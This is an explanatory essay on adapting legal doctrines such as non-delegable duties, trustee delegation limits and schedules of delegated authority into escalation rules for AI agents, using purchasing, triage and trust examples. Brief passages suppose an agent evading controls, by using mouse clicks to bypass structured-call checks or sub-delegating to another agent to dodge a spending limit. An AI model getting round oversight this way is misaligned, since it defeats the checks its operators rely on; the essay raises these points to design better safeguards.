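# Non-delegable duties, reserved matters and delegated authority as models for AI agent escalation rules

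## What is an escalation rule, and which legal ideas might supply one?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, without a person approving each one. Any organisation that uses one must decide which actions the agent may take alone. An escalation rule sets this limit by specifying when the agent must stop and pass a decision to a person, and to which person.

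Employers, trustees, ministers and company boards were delegating work long before software existed, and lawyers had to work out what they could delegate, what they had to keep, and who was liable when the work went wrong. Non-delegable duties, reserved matters and schedules of delegated authority all came out of that effort, and each might supply escalation rules for AI agents. They come from different areas of law and corporate practice and serve different purposes, so we first need to define what an escalation rule has to do.

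### From a proposal to an act

On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions, mainly through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes agents that use such calls to query a search engine, read an organisation's private data or carry out a financial transaction with the user's credentials.

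*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides these systems into a model, which proposes actions, a harness, which mediates them, and an environment, which they change. The harness is the software around the model. It holds the list of available tools, the memory, the credentials and any spending limits or approval steps.

Suppose an agent needs to buy printer toner. The model writes a request that names an operation, such as "create purchase order", and gives the supplier, item, quantity and price. The harness checks this request against the company's policy. If the request passes, it goes to the ordering system, which checks the caller's identity and the form of the request, records it and returns a result. The model uses the result to choose its next step. Zhu and Cai want designers to keep the model's proposal, the harness's policy decision and the ordering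 system's final authorisation separate. An escalation rule belongs at the policy decision, when there is a specific proposal to check and no action has been taken yet. A company can put a policy engine there, which is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against written rules.

The rule can permit a proposed act, refuse it, or require a person's decision. If it permits the act, the call goes through. If it refuses, the call fails and the model has to try something else or give up. If it requires a decision, the call waits. Agent2Agent, an open protocol for passing tasks between agents, has a task state for this kind of wait, called "input-required"; the task resumes under the same identifier once somebody supplies the missing answer. Only this third outcome requires the rule to specify who decides, so a rule that requires approval without specifying whose is incomplete.

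A cautious company could require a person's decision every time. Some early agents came fairly close to this. AutoGPT needed the user's consent for certain actions, though Kolt notes that its developers meant to relax this requirement as the project matured. The obvious reason is that each question to the user takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

For software to give any of the three answers, the rule must be machine-checkable, meaning that software can decide from recorded facts, before the act, whether the rule is met. Tool calls make this much easier because the request includes the price as a number. An agent that works a website with mouse and keyboard is harder to check, because the harness receives a click at some position on a screen and must work out that the click means "buy". Zhu and Cai recommend structured calls where they are adequate, with the same policy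 applied to both routes, since otherwise an agent could use the mouse to get around the controls. They also note that even structured calls can each be permissible and still add up to a result that the policy forbids. Some rules therefore need a record of past acts as well as the details of the present one.

### Doing, deciding and answering

It is easy to run together three questions about an act:

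- Who may do it?
- Who must decide on it?
- Who answers for it?

In an ordinary office, doing an act, deciding on it and answering for it often fall to different parties. A clerk types the order, a manager approves it, and the company owes the supplier the money, even if the manager approved something useless. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent changes who does the act, but it doesn't settle who decides or who answers for the result.

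Technical work on agents has mostly dealt with who acts and who decides. Zhu and Cai, for example, define an agent's delegated authority by which changes it may initiate and whose authorisation it needs. They add that the person who operates the approval screen may be acting for someone else, and that the people affected by an act may have held neither role. The person named in the approval log may therefore not be the accountable person, meaning the person or organisation that answers for the agent's act whether or not they approved it.

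In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make this point more strongly. They write that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. They have an interest in this gap being wide because they are proposing a legal registry to fill it, but the distinction holds without the registry. For example, a valid password can let an agent into a system even if the person who issued the password had no right to do so.

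Working from engineering, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that delegation divides a task and also assigns authority and responsibility, which brings in accountability for the outcome. Sending sub-tasks to the right places is therefore only part of delegation.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

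The law of agency is the obvious place to look for an escalation rule, if only because it shares the word "agent". In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. Delegation means giving someone authority to act or decide, and sub-delegation means that the recipient passes that authority on to someone else.

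Much of agency law concerns how far an agent's authority extends. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent could reasonably take that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the second part with an office example. At 3 p.m., an employer tells an assistant that an urgent document must be in a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, when UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the employer had set no price, the matter was urgent, and the legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the employer consented.

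Apparent authority protects outsiders by letting them rely on authority that the principal's words or conduct made appear to exist. If a company has let a buyer place orders for years, it may have to honour one that broke an internal limit the supplier didn't know about.

Agency law contains something like an escalation rule. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which transactions to enter and which customers to target. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and, in some circumstances, ask the principal for clarification. But this duty depends on the agent noticing that something is unclear, so an agent that confidently misreads its instructions will not ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so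 that they ask more often. That might well help, but it would still be a tendency of the model, and nobody could tell from the records, before a given order, whether the model would ask. An escalation rule sets in advance the point at which the agent must escalate, and the agent has no say in it.

A more basic obstacle is that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one. Companies count as persons, but Blycha and colleagues report that the law has not yet given legal personhood to any AI system. *Operational Agency* (2026) states that AI is currently property and has no rights, duties or direct liability. The Law Commission of England and Wales has raised legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option in a paper that proposed no reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

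Desai and Riedl think it would be a mistake for the law to treat AI systems as agents for convenience. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the usual sanctions do not work on it. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay or become personally liable for the deal, but software has no stake in avoiding either. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law presumes one principal and one agent, while control over an AI system comes in layers. However, Desai and Riedl observe that a developer can require an AI agent to report to its principal and leave it little room to disobey, which is more than any employer can do with a human.

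In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

English law appears to be heading the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on non-deliberate harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, summarises the reasoning in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, liable for another person's wrong. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot commit a wrong for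 which someone else could be vicariously liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, and a careless user can be liable in ordinary negligence. The statement does not bind the courts, and it does not cover how contracts made by AI are formed, which is the issue most relevant to a purchasing department.

An escalation rule can therefore let an AI agent carry out an act, and a company might even let the agent decide on small ones, but the agent is never answerable for the act. People who call a company an AI agent's "principal", or talk of "delegating" to it, are speaking by analogy, because in law the company is using a tool.

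### Three legal families

The holder of a non-delegable duty stays liable for its careful performance, whoever does the work. Despite the duty's name, the holder can usually delegate the work, but not the liability. This family of legal ideas therefore addresses who is liable. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's final statement gives as examples an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, and concludes that the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

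A non-delegable duty is an odd candidate for an escalation rule because it determines who is liable afterwards and provides no test for when software should stop beforehand. Its influence may be indirect, because an organisation that must answer for an act even after delegating it has good reason to want a say in it. The separate duty of personal performance does restrict who may do the act, because it requires a named person to carry it out and not hand it over.

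A reserved matter is a decision that a body, usually a company board, keeps for itself. Many listed companies publish a schedule of their reserved matters. Staff may prepare the decision and carry it out, but the body itself must make it.

Anyone searching for "reserved matters" will first find two unrelated meanings. Under the Scotland Act 1998, reserved matters are the subjects, such as defence, on which the Scottish Parliament may not legislate. In English planning law, they are details of a building project, such as layout and landscaping, that an outline planning permission leaves for later approval.

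A schedule of delegated authority is a table that states which role may approve which kind of commitment, and up to what amount. Of the three ideas, it is the closest to an escalation rule as it stands, because each limit marks where someone must stop acting alone and each row identifies who must decide above that limit. The company owes the supplier the price of a properly approved order whoever approved it, so the schedule does not affect who is liable to the supplier.

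### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of buying supplies. The agent can place orders through the company's purchasing system, and the company has set these limits:

| Role | What it may commit or approve |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agent (AI) | Up to £5,000 per order, and up to £20,000 per supplier in any 30 days |
| Manager | Up to £100,000 |
| Finance director | Up to £1 million |
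| Board | Anything larger, and any contract that is "material" |

The agent may place an order for £4,500 of toner because it is under £5,000, provided that the company's records show enough room under the 30-day limit. Four such orders with one supplier in a month total £18,000, and a fifth would take the total to £22,500, which is over the limit. The fifth order therefore has to go to the manager, even though it is no larger than the others and the model may not identify it as unusual. It is unclear whether the manager would be approving £4,500 of toner or £22,500 of spending with one supplier.

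Now suppose the agent finds a supplier offering a good price on cleaning products in return for a promise to buy from nobody else for three years. The first order is £3,000, well within the agent's limit. But the board must decide on any "material" contract, and the agent can't tell from the price whether this one is material. "Material" is an open-textured term, meaning that applying it to a new case takes judgment, and the table contains no number for the software to compare.

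The table also omits reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on acts that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones such as drafting the email. In the table, a £4,000 order that the company can return within a fortnight gets the same treatment as one it cannot return at all.

Or the agent might spend £900 on safety harnesses for the warehouse from a new and very cheap supplier. The order is within every limit and far too small to be material, so no one reviews it. If a harness fails and a worker falls, the company's duty to provide a safe system of work becomes relevant, and the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that the agent stayed within its £5,000 limit.

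## What does a non-delegable duty forbid?

The company whose AI agent bought the cheap safety harnesses owes its warehouse workers a non-delegable duty. The company was free to delegate the purchase, so the duty forbids hardly anything except using that delegation as a defense against an injured worker.

In *Ft. Lowell-NSS Ltd. Partnership v. Kelly* (1990), the Arizona Supreme Court called the term "non-delegable duty" "somewhat of a misnomer". In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on one house cut carelessly into the wall it shared with the house next door, and part of both houses collapsed. Lord Blackburn held that the first house's owner had been free to hire the builder and to take an indemnity (a promise of reimbursement) from him, but was still liable to the neighbour. The UK Supreme Court drew on *Hughes*, among other cases, in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

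### The swimming lesson

On 5 July 2000, a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a pool in Basildon, Essex, for a swimming lesson during school hours. Her group had a swimming teacher, Ms Burlinson, and a lifeguard, Ms Maxwell. The girl got into difficulty, and someone found her hanging vertically in the water. She survived with a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen.

Neither Burlinson nor Maxwell worked for Essex County Council, the education authority responsible for the school. The council had hired Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services, and she had supplied them both. Stopford appeared to be an independent contractor, meaning someone who runs their own business and decides how to do the work. This made it hard to sue the council, because courts have extended vicarious liability to relationships that closely resemble employment, but never to a truly independent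 contractor.

The girl's lawyers therefore argued that the council itself had owed her a duty to see that whoever gave the lessons gave them carefully. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's breach of duty, whereas the holder of a non-delegable duty breaks its own duty when its contractor is careless, even if it chose the contractor carefully.

A High Court judge struck out this argument before any trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed by a majority. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it, with Lord Sumption giving the main judgment. The justices held that the council was in breach if Burlinson or Maxwell had been negligent and the girl had been injured as a result. They did not decide whether anyone had been negligent, because no court had yet heard the evidence.

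Lady Hale tested the result by imagining three ten-year-olds, each hurt in a careless swimming lesson. Amelia attends an independent school, which has contracted to provide lessons and is liable under that contract. Belinda attends a large council school whose swimming teachers are council employees, so the council is vicariously liable. Clara attends a small state-funded faith school that brings in an outside firm. She has no contract to rely on, and none of the school's employees was at fault. All three girls have to go to school and do what the staff tell them, and they have no say in who teaches them to swim. Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would be perplexed to learn that only Clara could not sue her school.

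The non-delegable duty exists to protect pupils in Clara's position. Her case is also the relevant comparison when a school replaces an outside firm with software, because there is again no employee for whose carelessness the school could be vicariously liable.

### When the duty arises

English law recognises these duties in two sorts of case. In the first, the hazard cases, someone hires a contractor for dangerous work. The earliest, from the 1860s, concerned dangers in public places, and a 1934 decision extended the duty to "extra-hazardous" operations generally. Lord Sumption thought many of the hazard cases drew arbitrary lines between ordinary and extraordinary hazards. He put them aside because the case before him was about teaching children to swim, which is not extra-hazardous on any view.

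In the protective cases, the holder has already taken someone into its care. It must then actively protect that person, where most people need only avoid causing harm. Lord Sumption gave these cases five defining features:

1. The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. Prisoners and care-home residents are other likely examples.
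2. A relationship already exists that places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether personally, through employees or through outsiders.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the custody or care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
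5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect.

Non-delegable duties are an exception to the usual principle that people are liable only for their own carelessness, and Lord Sumption wanted to stop the exception from "eating up the rule". One limit is that the defendant must have control over the claimant, for the purpose of a function that the defendant has taken on. He rejected the suggestion that the defendant must also control the place where the injury happens. A council does not run the pool, and usually can't direct the contractor either.

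Several older cases fall outside the duty for this reason. An education authority was not liable for a careless taxi firm, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for transport. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital that treated soldiers' families under contract, because it had arranged the treatment without undertaking to provide it. A hospital that sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory was also not liable, because the patient was not in the hospital's care.

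A school that has not been careless itself is also not liable for the negligence of contractors on holiday trips, or of zoos and theatres that pupils visit. It is normally not liable for a bus driver's negligence either, though Lady Hale thought it might be if it had undertaken to provide transport and put the pupils in the driver's charge.

Lord Sumption also accepted that courts should impose the duty on schools only where this is fair, just and reasonable, given what it may cost a public service. He doubted that the cost would be great, because until fairly recently schools had used their own staff for most of this work and would have been vicariously liable for them.

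*Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* (Cambridge Law Journal, 2015) accepts that there is a case for making businesses and public bodies answer for their contractors now that they outsource so much. But it argues that courts should do this openly, by extending vicarious liability, rather than through analogies with contract. The choice may mostly affect what the liability is called when the contractor is human, but it has consequences for software because vicarious liability requires another person to have committed a wrong.

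### Who pays in the end

American law starts from the same general rule, that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence. The rule is in section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, and the next twenty sections set out exceptions to it. Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip* quotes a Minnesota court that already thought in 1937 that the rule was important mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

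The exceptions in sections 410 to 415 cover the employer's own fault, such as hiring an incompetent contractor. The later exceptions make the employer liable without personal fault. *Ft. Lowell* concerned one of these, a landowner's duty to keep premises safe for visitors. Josephine Jula was showing a new tenant the electronic keypad at a storage facility when it gave her a severe shock. An electrical subcontractor had installed the keypad, and the facility's owner said it knew of no defect. The Arizona Supreme Court held that an owner can be liable even after taking every precaution. Jula still had to prove that the contractor had been negligent. The test was whether the owner would have been liable if it had done the same work itself.

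This requirement separates a non-delegable duty from strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if nobody was careless. The California Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Maloney v. Rath*, a 1968 case about failed car brakes. But in a companion case, the court put the burden on the car's owner to show that neither the owner nor any agent had been negligent. That makes it much easier for a victim to win, particularly if nobody can say exactly what went wrong.

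A holder who has paid the victim will usually want to recover some of the money from the contractor. In *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* (2024), the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the holder could instead pay only its own share from the start. The owners of a block of flats in New South Wales sued the developer and the head builder over defects. A 2020 statute requires anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid losses from such defects, and choosing a subcontractor carefully does not discharge the duty. The defendants blamed several other firms and relied on proportionate liability, a rule that limits what each wrongdoer pays to its share of the responsibility.

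Suppose a court holds the builder 40% responsible for a A$1 million loss and a bankrupt subcontractor 60%. Under proportionate liability, the builder pays A$400,000 and the flat owners lose the rest. A majority of the High Court decided that the developer and builder could not reduce their liability this way for work they had entrusted to others, so in this example the builder would owe the full A$1 million. Stevenson, Clohesy and Knight conclude in *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* that developers and builders now have to bring their own claims for contribution. The court left open whether subcontractors can still use the defence.

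### When the delegate is software

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation draft dealt only with vicarious liability. Its final statement also discusses non-delegable duties, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) counts this discussion among the most important additions. The statement is not binding but will probably have some influence. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the initiative and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the group.

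The Taskforce's main example is an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in England, which buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. Oddly, Whittaker lists public authorities' use of AI among the subjects that the statement excludes. The exclusion presumably covers challenges to official decisions and not injury claims, because otherwise it would rule out the Taskforce's own example.

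The trust may then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, warn that the trust's contract with the developer may limit or prevent the claim. The developer may also have trouble passing the cost on. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to get the protection they need from the companies that supply the underlying models. However, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. This should help a trust more if it uses an agent than if it uses a simple image reader.

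Lord Sumption's list is harder to apply to some agents than to others. For example, an AI tutor running science practicals in a primary school might tell a ten-year-old to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The pupil is vulnerable and in the school's charge, neither the pupil nor the parents chose the tutor, and teaching science is part of what the school has undertaken to do. It is less clear whether the tutor has custody of the pupil. If a teacher is in the room and can stop the experiment, the teacher still has charge of the pupil, and a court might treat the tutor as teaching material, like a textbook. If the tutor runs the session alone and the pupils must do as it tells them, its position is close to Ms Burlinson's. If the pupil uses the tutor at home in the holidays because the school recommended it, the school probably owes no non-delegable duty.

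A hospital triage agent is an easier fit. A woman arrives with chest pain, the agent questions her and ranks her as non-urgent, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room. She is a patient, she had no say in who or what assessed her, and deciding how urgently patients need treatment is as integral to a hospital's work as diagnosis. The case would be less clear if she had used the agent at home through the hospital's website, since the hospital might not yet have taken her into its care.

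The requirement that the third party was negligent is then a problem for both examples, because an AI agent is not a "party" and has no legal duty it could carelessly break.

A court could look for a careless person behind the software, such as a developer who never tested the triage agent on women with heart disease. Mandagere reports that a developer may owe a duty if it should have known that its scan-reading software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The hospital would then be liable for the developer's negligence, much as Essex would be for that of Stopford's staff. But if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the failure, there may be no negligence to make the hospital liable.

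A second possibility is to treat the agent as hospital equipment, so that there is no delegate. American practice leans this way. Colorado Lawyer (2026) reviews litigation and regulation over Colossus, a program insurers used in handling claims, and finds that courts and regulators treated it as part of the insurer's own conduct. Treating the agent as equipment keeps the hospital responsible for it, but also turns the case into an ordinary negligence claim, which the hospital would win if it had chosen, tested and supervised the agent well.

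A court could instead judge only the work, by asking whether a nurse who ranked this woman as non-urgent on these facts would have been negligent. The Arizona test is close to this, because under it a court considers what would follow if the employer had done the same work itself. *Woodland* offers some support too. Lord Sumption quoted Lord Browne-Wilkinson's earlier view that a hospital is liable for a staff member's negligent act whether or not that person broke any separate duty to the patient. Negligence in this sense describes how well someone did the job, regardless of their own legal position.

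Judging the work seems the best of these answers. It fits the Taskforce's conclusion, reported by Mishcon de Reya, that a holder is likely to be liable even if it took care in adopting AI. It also means that Clara would not lose her claim just because her school bought software. But English courts have heard very few AI cases, so the point is open. Comparing AI with human performance also has its own problems. A triage agent might miss fewer emergencies than the nurses it replaced and still miss one that any nurse would have caught. The hospital would be liable for that one, which seems right. But some systems find patterns that no nurse or doctor can see, so there is no human performance to compare them with.

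This gap can leave patients without a remedy. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong. The defence will argue that nobody was careless, and the patient may have to claim against the developer or supplier. Strict product liability is unlikely to help, because in the Taskforce's view the current law mostly does not cover pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this.

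*Acting with AI* (2026) would treat an AI agent more like an independent contractor. It argues that because the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, liability should fall on the developer or deployer who left the agent unconstrained, and not automatically on the user. This may be fair to someone who asks an agent to book a holiday. It would not free a hospital or school from liability, because non-delegable duties are an exception to the independent contractor rule on which the argument relies.

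### Does the duty call for a human decision?

The hospital cannot shed the duty, but it does not follow that somebody there must approve each triage ranking. That conclusion also assumes that the hospital must perform the duty itself and that it can make decisions only through people.

The best authority for this view is a remark by an Australian judge, Mason J, in *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), a case about a school that the Australian government had left New South Wales to run. He wrote, "Neither the duty, nor its performance, is capable of delegation." If he meant it literally, the holder of the duty would have to do the work itself. But the court held the government liable for a child's injury at the school, which is how a non-delegable duty ordinarily works, and did not tell it to take the school back. Lord Sumption, who borrowed a good deal from the Australian cases but declined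 to endorse every remark in them, wrote that the work "may well be delegable, and usually is".

The duty can even require delegation. In a 1938 case about the safety of coal miners, Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical qualifications to manage a mine must leave that work to an employee. The owner was still responsible. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager with no medical training who insisted on approving every triage decision would not be helping the hospital meet its duty.

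Approval doesn't discharge the duty either. Even if a council official had approved every one of Ms Burlinson's lesson plans, the council would have been just as liable for a careless lesson. Under this doctrine, human approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the duty.

Ordinary negligence law may still require a professional to check an AI system's output. Clyde & Co note that a professional who fails to do so risks a finding of negligence, and they report the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who might be at fault for not using an effective cancer-detection system. The requirements depend on the profession and the task, and a check that is obligatory now could be pointless in five years if the tools improve.

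What the non-delegable duty does supply is a financial motive. Let *p* be the chance that an act leads to an error for which the holder must pay, *L* the average payment, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of the review. On money alone, a review is worth having when:

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

If one triage decision in 5,000 led to a payment of £500,000, and a nurse would catch half of these errors (the numbers are invented), each review would save the hospital £50 on average. A review that costs £15 would therefore be worth paying for, but the same review of a toner order would not.

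If the developer agrees to reimburse 80% of any payment, the hospital's saving falls to £10. The £15 review then costs the hospital more than it saves, although patients are in just as much danger. An indemnity can therefore remove most of the motive for a human decision point without changing who is liable. An organisation that wants the check for its patients' sake has to write it into the escalation rule rather than rely on the financial incentive.

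### The accountable-person rule

What a specification can take from the doctrine is a rule about records. Every act that an agent may take should have at least one accountable person on file, and no approval, contract or sub-delegation can remove that person. For the examples so far, the entries might look like this:

| Act | Done by | Approved by | Accountable person | May have to reimburse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
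| Ranking a patient's urgency | Triage agent | Duty nurse | NHS trust | Developer |
| Running a science practical | AI tutor | Class teacher | School authority | Developer |
| Buying safety harnesses for £900 | Purchasing agent | Nobody | The company | Supplier |

An AI system cannot appear in the accountable-person column. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar position on the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent owes a principal. An AI agent cannot owe duties, so they have to move to someone else, such as the deployer. An organisation may want to name an employee to contact when something goes wrong, but that employee does not replace the organisation in the record, just as the duty in *Woodland* was the council's regardless of which teacher went to the pool.

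Approval belongs in a separate column because a duty nurse who accepts a ranking does not take over the trust's duty. If the nurse was careless, the trust may also be vicariously liable for the nurse's carelessness. Contracts belong in the last column. Lord Blackburn's house owner could recover money from the builder but was still liable to the neighbour. Similarly, an indemnity from an AI developer lets the trust recover money but does not remove its liability.

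However, a non-delegable duty allows other parties to be liable too. Lady Hale saw no objection to holding more than one wrongdoer liable, and a negligent developer may owe the patient damages directly. A policy engine should therefore accept a second accountable person but reject any change that removes the first.

Software can check most of this. For example, it can refuse an act if the accountable-person field is empty or names an AI system. It cannot determine whether a non-delegable duty exists, because "especially vulnerable" and "integral" are open-textured terms, and Lady Hale warned against reading Lord Sumption's list as if it were a statute. A lawyer has to settle that question for each type of act before the agent starts work.

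Sub-delegation needs the most care, since agents can pass tasks to other agents very quickly, and the last agent may belong to a company that the hospital has never heard of. In *Woodland*, the council delegated the lessons to Stopford and, through her, to Burlinson, and the extra step made no difference to the council's duty. If the triage agent sends a patient's heart trace to a specialist agent run by another firm, the request should carry the trust's name, and the specialist agent's operator should be unable to replace that name with its own.

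## Which tasks must trustees, doctors and lawyers do themselves?

A triage agent that passes a patient's heart trace to another firm's agent is sub-delegating. The old legal maxim against this is *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". The reasoning is that a principal picks a delegate for that person's judgement and hasn't agreed to rely on anybody else's. For example, someone who trusts one estate agent to negotiate the price of their house has not agreed to let another agent do it.

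The principal can permit an agent to sub-delegate, and courts sometimes infer permission from the job or the custom of the trade. An agent can also delegate purely mechanical acts, which call for no judgement, without permission. For example, an estate agent can have a courier deliver the contract without asking the seller.

This works fairly well as a default for AI agents. Passing a task to another agent usually takes a recorded call, which a policy engine can block unless the organisation has allowed it. The exception for mechanical tasks is harder to automate. If a purchasing agent asks a second agent to convert a price from euros to pounds, the second agent has nothing to decide. Asking it for the best supplier of safety harnesses hands over the whole choice, yet both requests may use the same tool. A company would do better to list the mechanical tasks in advance than to have software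 judge each request.

Trustees, doctors and lawyers all have some tasks that they must do themselves. This duty of personal performance applies to the person who originally held the task, whereas the maxim applies to people who received their authority from someone else.

### Four decisions that trustees must keep

A trustee holds property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. Under older English law, trustees could delegate the carrying out of their decisions but had to make the important ones themselves. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Guide answers to the essay questions and problem scenarios* gives the example of Trudy, a trustee who could hire an agent to follow an investment policy she had chosen but could not let the agent choose it.

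The Trustee Act 2000 is more generous. Section 11(2), in *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians*, lets the trustees of a non-charitable trust delegate every function except these:

1. Any function relating to whether, or in what way, to distribute the trust's assets.
2. Any power to decide whether a fee or other payment should come out of income or capital.
3. Any power to appoint a trustee.
4. Any power, under the trust's own terms or another statute, to delegate the trustees' functions or to appoint a nominee or custodian to hold assets for them.

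Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then its capital to her children. The trustees can give the children some of the capital early. They use an AI agent to keep the accounts and make payments.

Appointing a trustee is the easiest of the four for software to recognise because it normally requires a formal document. An agent that keeps accounts has no reason to produce such a document, so the policy engine can block it.

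The choice between income and capital is also easy to find, because each payment in the ledger must be charged to one or the other. A £2,000 legal fee comes out of the widow's money if it is charged to income and the children's if it is charged to capital. The policy engine can send every such choice to the trustees. But if the accounting software fills in "income" by default, whoever wrote the default may have made the trustees' decision for them, and the engine won't flag the payment.

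The statute also applies the maxim by barring trustees from delegating their power to delegate. Software can detect the most obvious signs that an AI agent is delegating, such as issuing a password to another agent or opening an account with a custodian. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) add that an agent who takes over a function is generally bound by any specific restrictions attached to it. A chain of AI agents needs the same rule, since otherwise an agent could avoid a spending limit by asking another agent to place the order.

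Distribution is the most difficult case. Software can easily spot a payment into a child's bank account, but the payment may simply carry out a decision the trustees made last week. The agent can also influence a distribution without paying anybody. If it ranks the children's requests by need and the trustees always follow the ranking, the agent has in effect made the choice, even though the trustees' approval is on record for every payment. The words "relating to" may well cover the ranking, but no payment check would catch it.

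For charitable trusts, section 11(3) instead lists what trustees may delegate, and they must do everything else themselves. The list covers carrying out decisions the trustees have already made, managing investments, and raising funds other than through a trade that is integral to the charity's purpose. A minister can add to the list by order. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, Parliament wanted to separate earning money for a charity from carrying out its purposes.

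Programmers would call the private trust's list a blocklist and the charity's an allowlist. An allowlist stops acts that nobody foresaw, which a blocklist would let through. An allowlist therefore seems better for AI agents, which are more likely than a stockbroker to try something unforeseen.

Section 11(1) lets trustees authorise "any person" to act as their agent. An AI system is a tool, not a person, so trustees who use one are presumably exercising the function themselves rather than delegating it. Read too literally, this would let a trustee have a chatbot decide which child should receive the money, even though the trustee may not leave that decision to a stockbroker. A court would probably ask whether the trustee had really made the decision.

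### The surgeon's conversation

In 2007 Megan Shinal learned that a non-malignant brain tumour had come back. She saw the neurosurgeon Steven Toms for 20 minutes. By his account, he told her that removing the whole tumour offered the best chance of long-term survival, while removing part of it was safer in the short term but would probably let it grow back. She decided to have surgery but did not choose between the two approaches. His physician assistant later answered her questions about scarring and radiation, and gave her more information at a visit where she signed the consent form. During the operation Toms perforated her carotid artery, causing a brain injury and partial blindness. She sued, saying she would have chosen the safer approach had she known about it.

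In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ordered a new trial after jurors found for Toms, a doctor accused of failing to obtain a patient's informed consent. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could count anything the patient learned from a qualified person assisting him. According to *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018), the court reasoned that a doctor who has no direct, two-way conversation with a patient cannot be confident that the patient understands the risks and alternatives. Toms's own testimony didn't help him, because he had said of the consent conversation, "I have to hear it, I have to know it." Newman Williams' *Divided Pa Supreme Court Says Doctors Can Obtain Informed Consent* (2017) quotes the majority's conclusion that the duty "belongs solely to the physician".

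The vote was 4–3, as Robeznieks reports in *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*. Justice Baer, dissenting, would have let doctors give the task to their staff while remaining liable for it, which is the kind of non-delegable duty found in *Woodland*. The majority went further and required doctors to inform patients themselves.

This rule lasted four years. Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017* describes how surgeons had to explain anaesthesia, which was outside their expertise, while nurse anaesthetists, who were experts in it, could no longer obtain consent for it. In June 2021 Pennsylvania passed Act 61, which lets a physician delegate obtaining consent to a "qualified practitioner", such as another physician, a physician assistant, a midwife or certain nurses. The physician remains responsible for the patient's overall care.

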